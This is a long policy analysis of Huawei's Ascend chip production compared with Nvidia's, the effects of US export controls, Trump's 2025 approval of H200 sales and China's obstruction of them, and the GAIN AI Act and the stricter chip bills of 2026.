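Huawei's production is likely to grow quickly, but so is Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei. That ratio may fall to 11 by 2028, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period, so more HBM alone would not let Huawei catch up.

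Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei would produce only 12% to 18% as much in 2030 as Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. Huawei plans to get around SMIC's limits by stacking layers of circuits, but the first Ascend chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to do something similar with much finer circuits.

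McGuire expected Huawei to have nothing better than the H200 until it released the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. But in September 2026 Huawei announced that the 960 was three quarters ahead of schedule and would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). We can't infer from the earlier launch how many chips Huawei can make.

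### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei can compensate for weak chips by linking more of them. In 2025 it introduced CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of its 910C chips in 16 racks. Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, joins 72 chips in one rack.

Nvidia makes these links with copper cables, which work well only over short distances. Huawei uses copper within each rack and optical links between racks. As a result, every 910C can send 400 gigabytes a second to the others, even when all 384 are sending at once. An Nvidia Blackwell chip can send 900 gigabytes a second within its rack, but only 100 to chips outside it.

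On paper, the two systems are about equally powerful. McGuire calculated that the best American chips of late 2025 were about five times as powerful as the 910C, so 72 of them match about 360 910Cs. CloudMatrix also suits mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek's. Huawei can spread their subnetworks over hundreds of chips, so that each chip has to store only a few, and most of the messages between chips are very short.

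CloudMatrix's drawback is that it draws four times as much power as the Nvidia rack. If the rack draws 140 kilowatts and CloudMatrix 560, then at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour CloudMatrix would use about $390,000 of electricity a year, almost $300,000 more than the rack. That expense is substantial but not prohibitive, since CloudMatrix's 384 chips would cost about $3 million at $8,000 each, roughly what Huawei earns per chip. McGuire also counts electricity generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States.

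CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack, so it does not solve the chip shortage. City News Service reported that customers had installed over 1,000 systems built from 910Cs by September 2026. If each contained 384 chips, they used at least 384,000, more than half of the 910Cs that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in 2025. McGuire calculated that even in his high case Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 comparable racks.

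Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so distant chips share links that may become congested. The system's performance will depend on software that keeps most of the communication between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well this works.

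### How DeepSeek has used Ascend chips

DeepSeek got 60% of the H100's performance from the 910C, well below the 80% that the chip's specifications suggest. (McGuire names the H100 as the comparison chip in one place and the H200 in another.) If all of Huawei's chips fell short by the same proportion, its 2026 output would be equivalent to 660,000 H100s (less than 3% of Nvidia's output) instead of 880,000. The shortfall is probably due in part to Huawei's software platform, CANN, which is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

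Huawei's chips have been harder to use for training than for inference. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also reported that Huawei's chips had delayed the model. These accounts are second-hand, but the difficulty is plausible because training uses thousands of chips on the same calculation for weeks, and a fault in one can hold up the rest. In inference, a company can spread users' questions over many separate groups of chips, so a fault in one group affects few users.

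DeepSeek worked more closely with Huawei on V4, which it released in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to adapt its software but did not offer the same to Nvidia or AMD. Huawei's full range of linked systems could run the model the day it was released. This is good evidence that Ascend chips had become practical for inference with a leading Chinese model, but not that DeepSeek trained V4 on them.

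The Ascend 950 can do the kind of 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek uses, which the 910C cannot do directly. The 910C performs about 790 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while the 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. So although the 950 is supposedly the weaker chip, it is faster for models that use 8-bit numbers.

By November 2026 DeepSeek had also published tools for running calculations and exchanging data on Huawei's 950, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China* (2026). Other developers can build on these tools. DeepSeek gives Huawei feedback on its chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. If other Chinese companies do the same, Huawei's software could improve faster than its hardware.

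### Why Huawei's revenue is high and its output low

Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The estimate, which the Financial Times attributed to unnamed sources, was based on orders Huawei had received by the beginning of May (CNA, *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year*, 2026).

Huawei's $12 billion is a lot of money for the company, but it is only 5% of what Nvidia's chips would bring in. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would bring in about $236 billion at about $40,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses for the B300. Huawei's percentage is only slightly higher for revenue than for computing power.

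Chinese buyers also seem to pay more for the same amount of computing. If Huawei makes 1.5 million chips in 2026, it earns about $8,000 per chip, or $13,600 per H100-equivalent, while Nvidia earns about $10,300 per H100-equivalent. The comparison is rough because Huawei's orders probably grew after May and Nvidia sells many chips at other prices. But a shortage would be expected to raise prices, and Tom's Hardware reported that the price of the 950PR had risen by about 20%.

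There is other evidence of a shortage. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, claimed Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. But IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 put Nvidia ahead, with 678,000 chips to Huawei's 572,000. Huawei may have overtaken Nvidia over the summer, or Xu and IDC may have counted smuggled chips differently. Baptista and Pan noted that IDC did not specify whether it had included them.

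Unit counts are a poor guide to computing power. At Epoch AI's average performance per Huawei chip for the year, Huawei's 572,000 chips equal about 340,000 H100s. IDC did not identify the models of the Nvidia chips, which would equal about 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s and 678,000 if they were all H200s. Exame reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for the Chinese government's permission to enter the mainland in large numbers. Their combined arithmetic capacity was about two thirds that of all the chips Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce in 2026.

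## Whether export controls created Huawei's AI chip business

In December 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson said that three years of "overbroad export controls" had "fueled America's foreign competitors", as quoted in Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Huawei was the most important of those competitors. The claim is that without the controls Huawei would sell fewer AI chips and improve them more slowly.

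The controls did not literally create the business, because Huawei had an AI chip at least two years before Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. McGuire noted that TSMC made this early Ascend chip, the 910A, until 2020, when the first Trump administration barred Huawei from using TSMC's factories. Losing access to those factories ended the chip's production.

### Demand and supply

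Limits on Nvidia's sales to China raise demand for Huawei's chips, because companies that cannot buy from Nvidia need another supplier. Limits on chipmaking tools, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and Huawei's use of TSMC reduce the number of chips Huawei can make. So the likely effect of lifting controls depends on which ones Washington lifts.

| Controls lifted | Demand for Huawei's chips | Huawei's supply |
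|---|---|---|
| Only those on Nvidia's sales | Falls, if Beijing lets companies buy | Unchanged at first |
| Only those on tools, HBM and TSMC | Stays high | Rises |
| All of them | Falls, if Beijing lets companies buy | Rises |

Supply, rather than demand, clearly limited Huawei's chip sales in 2025 and 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first, according to a letter from Moolenaar to Lutnick published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). During such a shortage, keeping Nvidia out of China raises the price of Huawei's chips but hardly increases the number it sells. The limits on HBM also probably prevented Huawei from making millions of chips. If the first half of the claim refers to all the controls together, it is therefore wrong for these two years.

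The second half, about improvement, is harder to judge. High prices give Huawei money for research, and a shortage of Nvidia chips gives Chinese programmers a reason to learn Huawei's software. DeepSeek spent months rewriting its core code for Huawei's CANN platform, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. But if Huawei could still use TSMC, it could get denser chips than SMIC can make, without waiting years for Chinese factories to improve. The Next Web also pointed out that Huawei's Chinese rivals have their own software, so no Chinese company has the hold over developers that CUDA gives Nvidia.

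People who argue most forcefully that export controls created Huawei's AI chip business tend to ignore its supply constraints. In RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy*, Ginn, the head of an AI data-centre company, wrote that sanctions had "forced Beijing inward". He said SMIC had made all of the 800,000 or more Ascend chips expected in 2025, and that Huawei would make 5 million in 2026. But the research firm TechInsights found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in the Ascend 910C, and Huawei had far too little high-bandwidth memory to make 5 million chips.

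### China's chip policy before 2022

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted them. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes a programme that began in 2014 and 2015 and has received an estimated $150 billion of public money. The government wanted Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they reached about 30%.

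One reason for the shortfall was that Chinese companies did not want Chinese chips. Officials had pressed them for decades to buy domestic chips, but foreign ones were generally better. According to CSIS, the controls gave companies the reason to switch that this pressure had not, because any company that depended on American chips now had to worry about losing them. Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment also gained, with their share of the Chinese market rising from 10–15% before Washington tightened the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

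This is the best evidence for the claim, because companies' behaviour changed while the government's aim stayed the same. However, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two months after the first broad controls, and demand for AI chips soared around the world. Huawei would probably have sold many more chips after 2022 under any American policy. The equipment figures are also weak evidence about AI chips, since CSIS thinks the gains were probably in tools for older kinds of chip.

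CSIS also mentions that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls". The controls came into force in October, so they can explain little of the full-year decline.

### Who kept Nvidia out of China?

The United States barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, but Beijing also discouraged companies from buying its weaker ones. Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025) noted that shares in Cambricon, another Chinese maker of AI chips, surged when Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20 in August 2025. China's industry ministry had reportedly told telecoms operators in 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

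Beijing therefore helped create Huawei's protected market. Those who blame the American controls can plausibly reply that Beijing learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers, which would explain why officials became stricter. But Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency since at least 2014, and might have excluded Nvidia anyway once Chinese chips were good enough.

Chinese buyers have shifted to domestic chips. The market research firm TrendForce projected that they would make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026, and Morgan Stanley expected Huawei to lead the Chinese makers by a wide margin. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, so the earlier statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that its share had fallen to zero was an exaggeration if he meant all its chips.

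The shift did not mean buyers preferred Huawei. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, by late October 2026 the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that was legal to export. If both governments had allowed free trade in chips, Huawei would probably have lost many customers.

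### Why Trump approved the H200

Trump's approval of the H200 in December 2025 looked like a chance to test whether export controls had created Huawei's AI chip business. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to "approved customers" in China, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell more powerful H200 GPUs* (2025), Trump wrote that the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and that Xi Jinping had "responded positively". The administration also argued that the H200 was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest chips.

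Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reported a different reason from a person familiar with the discussions, who said Trump had concluded that the sales carried less security risk because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to flooding the market to overwhelm Huawei.

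Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 roughly matches Nvidia's NVL72 but needs more than five times as many chips. US officials concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. That was at least three times Huawei's reported plan and at least ten times the Commerce Department's June estimate for all Chinese AI chips in 2025.

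Moolenaar objected in his December letter that the comparison of single systems ignored how few of them Huawei could build, and he asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the decision. His objection was sound, because the total amount of computing matters far more to a country's AI industry than the speed of one very large machine.

David Sacks gave another argument on 12 December, saying that selling "not the best but lagging chips" was meant to take market share from Huawei. This fits poorly with the security argument. If Huawei's systems were really as good as the H200 and it could make millions of chips, the H200 would be safe to sell but would win few customers. If Chinese companies badly needed the H200, selling it could take customers from Huawei but would also give China computing power it could not get at home. Matt Pottinger, the former deputy national security adviser, called the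 idea that such sales would discourage Huawei from catching up a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

### The terms of sale

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse a licence for any chip this powerful. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it would judge each application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips on its merits, provided that the exporter met several conditions:

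- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- Exports could not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples of the chips in the United States.
- Buyers had to screen their own customers, and exporters had to list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

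BIS would still refuse by default to let Chinese companies install the chips outside China, which partly addressed one of McGuire's objections, that the sales would help them build data centres around the world.

The first condition also limited the scale of exports. McGuire had examined a scenario in which Nvidia exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026. Under this condition, Nvidia would first have had to ship 6 million to American customers, more than all the AI chips it expected to make in 2025.

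Chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. The government could therefore collect its 25% as an import tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The tariff was presumably easier to defend in court than the 15% share of H20 revenue, which looked like an unconstitutional tax on exports.

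### What happened to the sales

Chinese officials obstructed the sales in the week of the BIS rule. Customs authorities told their agents that H200s could not enter the country, and other officials told technology companies not to buy them unless necessary, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. One source called the instructions "basically a ban for now".

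In April Lutnick told senators that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China. He said Beijing had not let companies buy them because it wanted to keep their investment "focused on their own domestic industry", according to The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. Sources also blamed disagreements on both sides over the terms. By July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler could report only "very few" shipments, according to the South China Morning Post.

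That month The Information reported that Beijing would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference where they could.

In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. She said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. The table compares the numbers reported at each stage. Its licensing figures include AMD's comparable chip and come from a congressional report described in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

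| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies' orders for H200s, December 2025 | over 2 million |
| Nvidia's and AMD's licence requests | over 3.4 million |
| BIS approvals by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| H200s reported waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, August to October 2026, at $27,000 a chip | about 89,000 |

The last estimate uses the H200 price that Chinese companies had reportedly agreed to pay. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile. At the same price, the stockpile would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Nvidia may not yet have counted many of those chips as sold, or the two anonymous sources for the stockpile may have been wrong. Either way, few H200s had officially reached the mainland. CNA reported that several large internet companies had received about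 10,000 each.

US licensing also helped keep the numbers low. BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell, and Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year.

### Would American sales hold Huawei back?

The episode shows that Washington cannot take market share from Huawei just by permitting sales. Beijing also has to let the chips in, and it has little reason to if they would hurt Huawei. Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks told Bloomberg, "They're rejecting our chips," and said the Chinese government had "figured out" the plan and wanted to support Huawei.

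Sacks could still argue that the refusal proves his point about competition, because Beijing would have had little reason to keep H200s from companies that wanted them so badly if the chips were no threat to Huawei. But Beijing may have feared that Washington would cut off supplies again, or it may have been bargaining for better chips. McGuire thought that was almost certainly why it had refused the H20. Washington then offered the H200, a much better chip, and Beijing mostly refused that too, which counts against his explanation unless Beijing was holding out for Blackwell.

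The conditions that Beijing reportedly set in July were worse for Sacks's plan than an outright ban. Huawei's chips are weakest at training, so Chinese companies would use Nvidia's chips for training, where they needed them most, while Huawei kept the inference market. Small sales of American chips on those terms would strengthen Chinese AI companies without hurting Huawei much.

Large H200 sales never took place, so their effect on Huawei is unknown. Even if Nvidia and AMD had delivered every chip that BIS approved by May, Huawei would probably have sold all it could make in 2026. Those chips would have roughly matched the computing power of Huawei's expected output for the year, but the original H200 orders exceeded the approvals by more than a million chips. Some of those orders may have been inflated, since buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. Huawei might still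 have had to lower its prices, which would have left it less money for research.

The case also does not show what would have happened if the United States had never imposed the controls. By December 2025 Chinese companies had spent three years adapting to them, and Beijing had seen Washington ban and then permit the H20 within a few months, so offering chips at that point could not undo the distrust.

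Nvidia's decision to stop shipping is weak evidence about Chinese policy, because the company was also in political trouble in Washington. Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had resigned days earlier in a scandal involving an executive whose company American officials were investigating for export violations. He returned after 11 days. But Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped them (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

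### A few years or a decade

Over a few years, the controls clearly leave China with less computing power. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would have given China more of it in 2026 than the country could otherwise produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. Selling them might have reduced Huawei's revenue, but Chinese AI companies would have had far more computing power.

The limits on supply may weaken over a decade, because they give Chinese toolmakers a protected market, just as the limits on Nvidia give Huawei one. CSIS cites reports that scientists in Shenzhen have built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine with help from former engineers of ASML, the only company that sells such machines. If Chinese factories could use them in large numbers, SMIC would lose its main disadvantage. But a working prototype is far from a reliable production machine, and China's failure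 to reach its 70% target is a reason to doubt its timetables.

The effect of the controls on Huawei's output can depend heavily on the period considered. Suppose, hypothetically, that the controls halve Huawei's output today but raise its growth from 30% a year to 50%. For almost five years, Huawei would make fewer chips than it would have without the controls, and after that it would make more. If the controls raise growth only to 40%, Huawei would need more than nine years to catch up. Nobody knows the true growth rates, and a small difference in them changes the catch-up date by years.

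It's also unclear how much of any faster growth Huawei would lose if Nvidia returned to China. Trump had just cleared Nvidia's H200 for sale there when Sacks complained that China was rejecting it. The same day, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in new support for its chip industry. As long as Beijing is willing to spend on that scale, Huawei can keep investing even if it loses some customers to Nvidia.

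## The GAIN AI Act and the chip bills of 2026

After the White House decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, China hawks in the Senate tried a new kind of restriction. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China or other countries of concern. Its sponsors, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), because Congress passes that bill every year. They failed in December 2025, but a year later three stricter chip bills were close to becoming law by the same route.

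### What the bill required

Banks introduced the most detailed Senate version, S. 3150, on 6 November 2025. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) covers data-centre chips that meet any one of several thresholds. One is a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The bill also covers chips with a lower total but a high performance density, and chips that can read their memory at 1,400 gigabytes a second or more.

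The H20 is covered because of the memory limit. The chip does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the first density test begins. A second test begins at 1,600, but the H20 is not quite dense enough to meet it. Its memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second is almost three times the limit.

Exporters would need a licence to send a covered chip to any company that is located in a country of concern, or that has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. The countries of concern are those under American arms embargoes or comparable sanctions, plus Hong Kong and Macau. Exporters would therefore need a licence to supply Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not a Malaysian company that rents its chips to Alibaba. The bill also exempts chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, even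 if the buyer uses them in one. That could exempt graphics cards like those Chinese internet companies ordered by the million in 2026.

To get a licence, a chipmaker would have to certify that it had served American buyers first. Suppose it normally delivers within six months and wants to sell 100,000 chips to a Chinese cloud company. It could not certify this if an American start-up were still waiting for 20,000 similar chips it had ordered eight months earlier.

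1. The chipmaker publishes a notice and gives American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips. A university asks for 10,000 and pays a deposit within the next 15 business days. The university gets preference, which leaves 90,000 for the Chinese company.
2. The chipmaker must certify that it has no backlog of American orders for the same chip, or for a comparable one that depends on a similar production process or supplies. It cannot, because the start-up's purchase order is two months late. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must refuse the licence for all 90,000 chips, although only 20,000 are overdue.
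3. The chipmaker delivers the start-up's chips and applies again. It now has to certify that it cannot reasonably foresee the Chinese sale causing a new American backlog, or reducing production capacity for American customers, within 12 months. If it has just told investors that it is sold out for the coming year, it can hardly do so.
4. It must also certify that the Chinese company is not getting a better price or better terms than American customers.

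BIS could still refuse a certified application on security grounds. If the start-up's order were only four months old, there would be no backlog, because the chipmaker would still be within its normal delivery time.

The certification treats chips that are already built the same as chips that have not yet been made. Selling the H20s that Nvidia had built for China by the spring of 2025 would have used no more manufacturing capacity, but an American backlog for the similar H100 would have blocked the sale.

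The bill would work much like a ban on chip sales to China while American companies wanted more chips than Nvidia could make. If their orders fell, Nvidia could easily make the required certification, and China could buy whatever BIS was willing to license. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the chips from the Chinese military, because that concern does not depend on American demand.

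### How S. 3150 differed from the version in the defence bill

The version in the defence bill began as an amendment that Banks and Warren filed on 2 September. Two days later Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, included the chip-priority requirement in his proposed NDAA text, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). The table compares S. 3150 with the September amendment, which appears in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025).

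| | September amendment | S. 3150, November |
|---|---|---|
| Where exports need a licence | Every country outside certain groups of allies and partners | Countries of concern, and companies elsewhere that belong to them |
| Chips | No exception for chips made for other uses | Only chips designed or marketed for data centres |
| Where American buyers come first | Countries under US arms embargoes, and countries that US intelligence believes host, or intend to host, a military or intelligence site linked to one of them | A fixed list from the export rules, plus Hong Kong and Macau |
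| Public notice | Terms of the planned sale, including price and quantity | Availability of the chips, with no duty to publish customers, prices, contract terms or delivery dates |
| Backlog | No definition | Documented orders that the chipmaker cannot fill within normal delivery times |
| Duty of the American buyer | To ask for the chips | To take material steps towards buying them within 15 business days |
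| Exemption for trusted American companies | None | Yes |

Wicker may have changed details of the amendment, but the industry's complaints about his version match the left-hand column. In a letter to the leaders of Congress on 5 September, John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected that the provision would extend controls to more than 140 additional countries and to chips for games consoles, and that it might count ordinary production time as a backlog (Neuffer 2025). He also warned that any American could halt an export indefinitely merely by signalling an interest in buying. S. 3150 dealt with each of these points. According to *“America First” for AI Chips*, by the law firm Baker Botts, the provision that the Senate passed in October had the same core as both texts: a right of first refusal and a promise that no American customers were waiting.

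The exemption in the last row gave supporters of export-led diffusion some of what they wanted. A "trusted" American company could install covered chips in any country outside the list without the usual licence, as long as it kept control of them, met security standards and did not place most of its computing power abroad. A company with 100,000 identical chips could put up to 50,000 of them in the United Arab Emirates, where the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed it 7,000. S. 3150 does not mention remote access, so it would not by itself have stopped such a company from renting the chips to Chinese customers.

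### The Senate vote and the case against the bill

The Senate passed the NDAA on 9 October 2025 by 77 votes to 20. The GAIN AI Act was in a package of amendments that senators treated as noncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The vote shows that few senators would hold up the defence bill over the Act's chip-priority rule, but not that 77 of them supported the rule.

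Banks presented the bill as a matter of putting America first. He said on Steve Bannon's podcast that, under the bill, chipmakers could not sell to China while Americans were waiting for the same chips. Warren said it would keep small businesses and start-ups from having to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". Both senators also wanted to deny China the chips for security reasons, but the argument that American buyers should come first could appeal to people who did not care much about China.

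Opponents replied that American customers were not waiting for chips. In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell called the bill a solution to a nonexistent problem. He quoted Nvidia's assurance that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who said in July that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, disagreed. MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, pointed out that customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips 12 months ahead, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said everything was sold out.

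Another problem with Howell's objection is that the bill could have done the "long-lasting damage" he predicted mainly if American customers really were waiting for chips. If there was no shortage, chipmakers could have made the certification easily, and the bill would have meant little more for them than paperwork and a few weeks' delay.

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (3 December 2025) made a better version of the argument, that American AI companies were short of electricity rather than chips. Amazon's chief executive had told investors in October that "maybe the bottleneck is power", and Microsoft's finance chief had said that her company had lacked space or power, not processors. The article discloses that both companies donate to Brookings. Their evidence is relevant but covers only two of the largest buyers, which Nvidia treats better than it treats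 start-ups. Amazon's chief executive also thought that the bottleneck might move to chips at some point.

Brookings also raised two technical objections. It argued that a Chinese buyer who knows an American can take the chips at the last minute will offer less for them, and that foreign chipmakers could exploit what the public notices revealed about American deals. The first objection is right, although a desperate buyer may not offer much less. The second applies much better to the September amendment, which required sellers to publish the price and quantity, than to S. 3150, which protects that information. The article was more persuasive about the risk of being judged in hindsight. A chipmaker may honestly expect no backlog and then lose months of output to a fault at a factory it does not own, and a regulator could accuse it of false certification.

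The White House cared most about market share. By late September David Sacks was urging Republican senators to drop the bill, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), and the administration feared that it would undermine the strategy of flooding world markets with American chips. Howell quoted Sacks's warning about poorer countries running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's CloudMatrix systems. That was a fair objection to a text that required licences for most of the world, but a poor one to S. 3150, which left exports to most poorer countries alone and made some of them easier.

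Howell also complained that the bill would ration older chips that Chinese buyers could otherwise buy freely. He seems to have meant the H20, but it had needed a licence since April 2025.

In January 2026 the administration adopted much of the idea it had opposed. Its rule on H200 sales barred exports that would delay an American order or take factory capacity from American customers. But BIS could interpret and change that rule as it liked, so the administration apparently objected mainly to having Congress write the terms into law.

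### Its removal in December 2025

On 3 December Huang met Trump and then told reporters that the GAIN AI Act was "even more detrimental to the United States" than the AI Diffusion Rule, as quoted in TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. The same day, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left the act out of the final defence bill. Banks later claimed that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

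Huang's meeting cannot have been the only reason. The White House had opposed the bill for more than two months, and the House had passed a defence bill with no such provision. Congress was unwilling to restrict Nvidia's sales in that bill, but it was willing to restrict other business with China. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that negotiators planned to keep a measure restricting American investment in Chinese technology.

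Trump approved H200 exports to China five days after Huang's visit. The hawks had already turned to the SAFE Chips Act, a bill from Republican Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Democrat Chris Coons that would have kept existing restrictions in place for more than two years.

### How far the sponsors relied on DeepSeek, GPT-5 or AGI

The senators behind the GAIN AI Act hardly relied on the 2025 model releases or AGI timelines to argue for it. Neither text of the act mentions DeepSeek, GPT-5 or AGI. Nor does the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, which is entirely about long waiting times and American technological leadership. Senator Jim Banks spoke of beating China "in the artificial intelligence race" in a National Review article reproduced in his office's *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025),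 but he did not say what would end the race or when. When he introduced S. 3150, he said the aim was to use American technology to strengthen "our own economy and security" first, according to his office's *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025).

This was a change for Warren, who had called DeepSeek an export control failure in February and cited reasoning models in April. Her new argument was about American start-ups' wait for chips, which does not depend on how far behind DeepSeek is or how good GPT-5 was. In the debate over the bill, Sacks was the one who mentioned DeepSeek, and he was arguing for exports.

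The sponsors justified their later bills more on military grounds, but gave no timeline either. When Banks introduced the AI Overwatch Act in the spring of 2026, he said that the winner of an "AI arms race" would determine "the future of global military superiority" (Senate Banking Committee, *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). The text of the Match Act that Representative Michael Baumgartner offered to the House that June also begins with AI's effect on military affairs and the balance of power (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

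### The stricter bills of 2026

Four proposals occupied the hawks in 2026. None of them revived the right of first refusal.

| Proposal | Purpose | Position on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern and give Congress more say over licences | Negotiators had cleared it for the NDAA |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way of tracking exported chips | Negotiators had cleared it for the NDAA |
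| Match Act | Stop allied as well as American companies from supplying China with restricted chipmaking tools | Negotiators had cleared it for the NDAA |
| Remote Access Security Act | Stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad | Not among the three, though the AI Overwatch Act contained similar provisions |

Republicans quarreled openly over the AI Overwatch Act. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted the government to notify Congress before licensing certain chips for countries such as China and Russia, as it does for major arms sales. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reported in January that Sacks had endorsed a post claiming the bill was meant to limit Trump's authority. Mast replied publicly that Sacks was free to recommend H200 sales to Trump, but that he himself advised against them.

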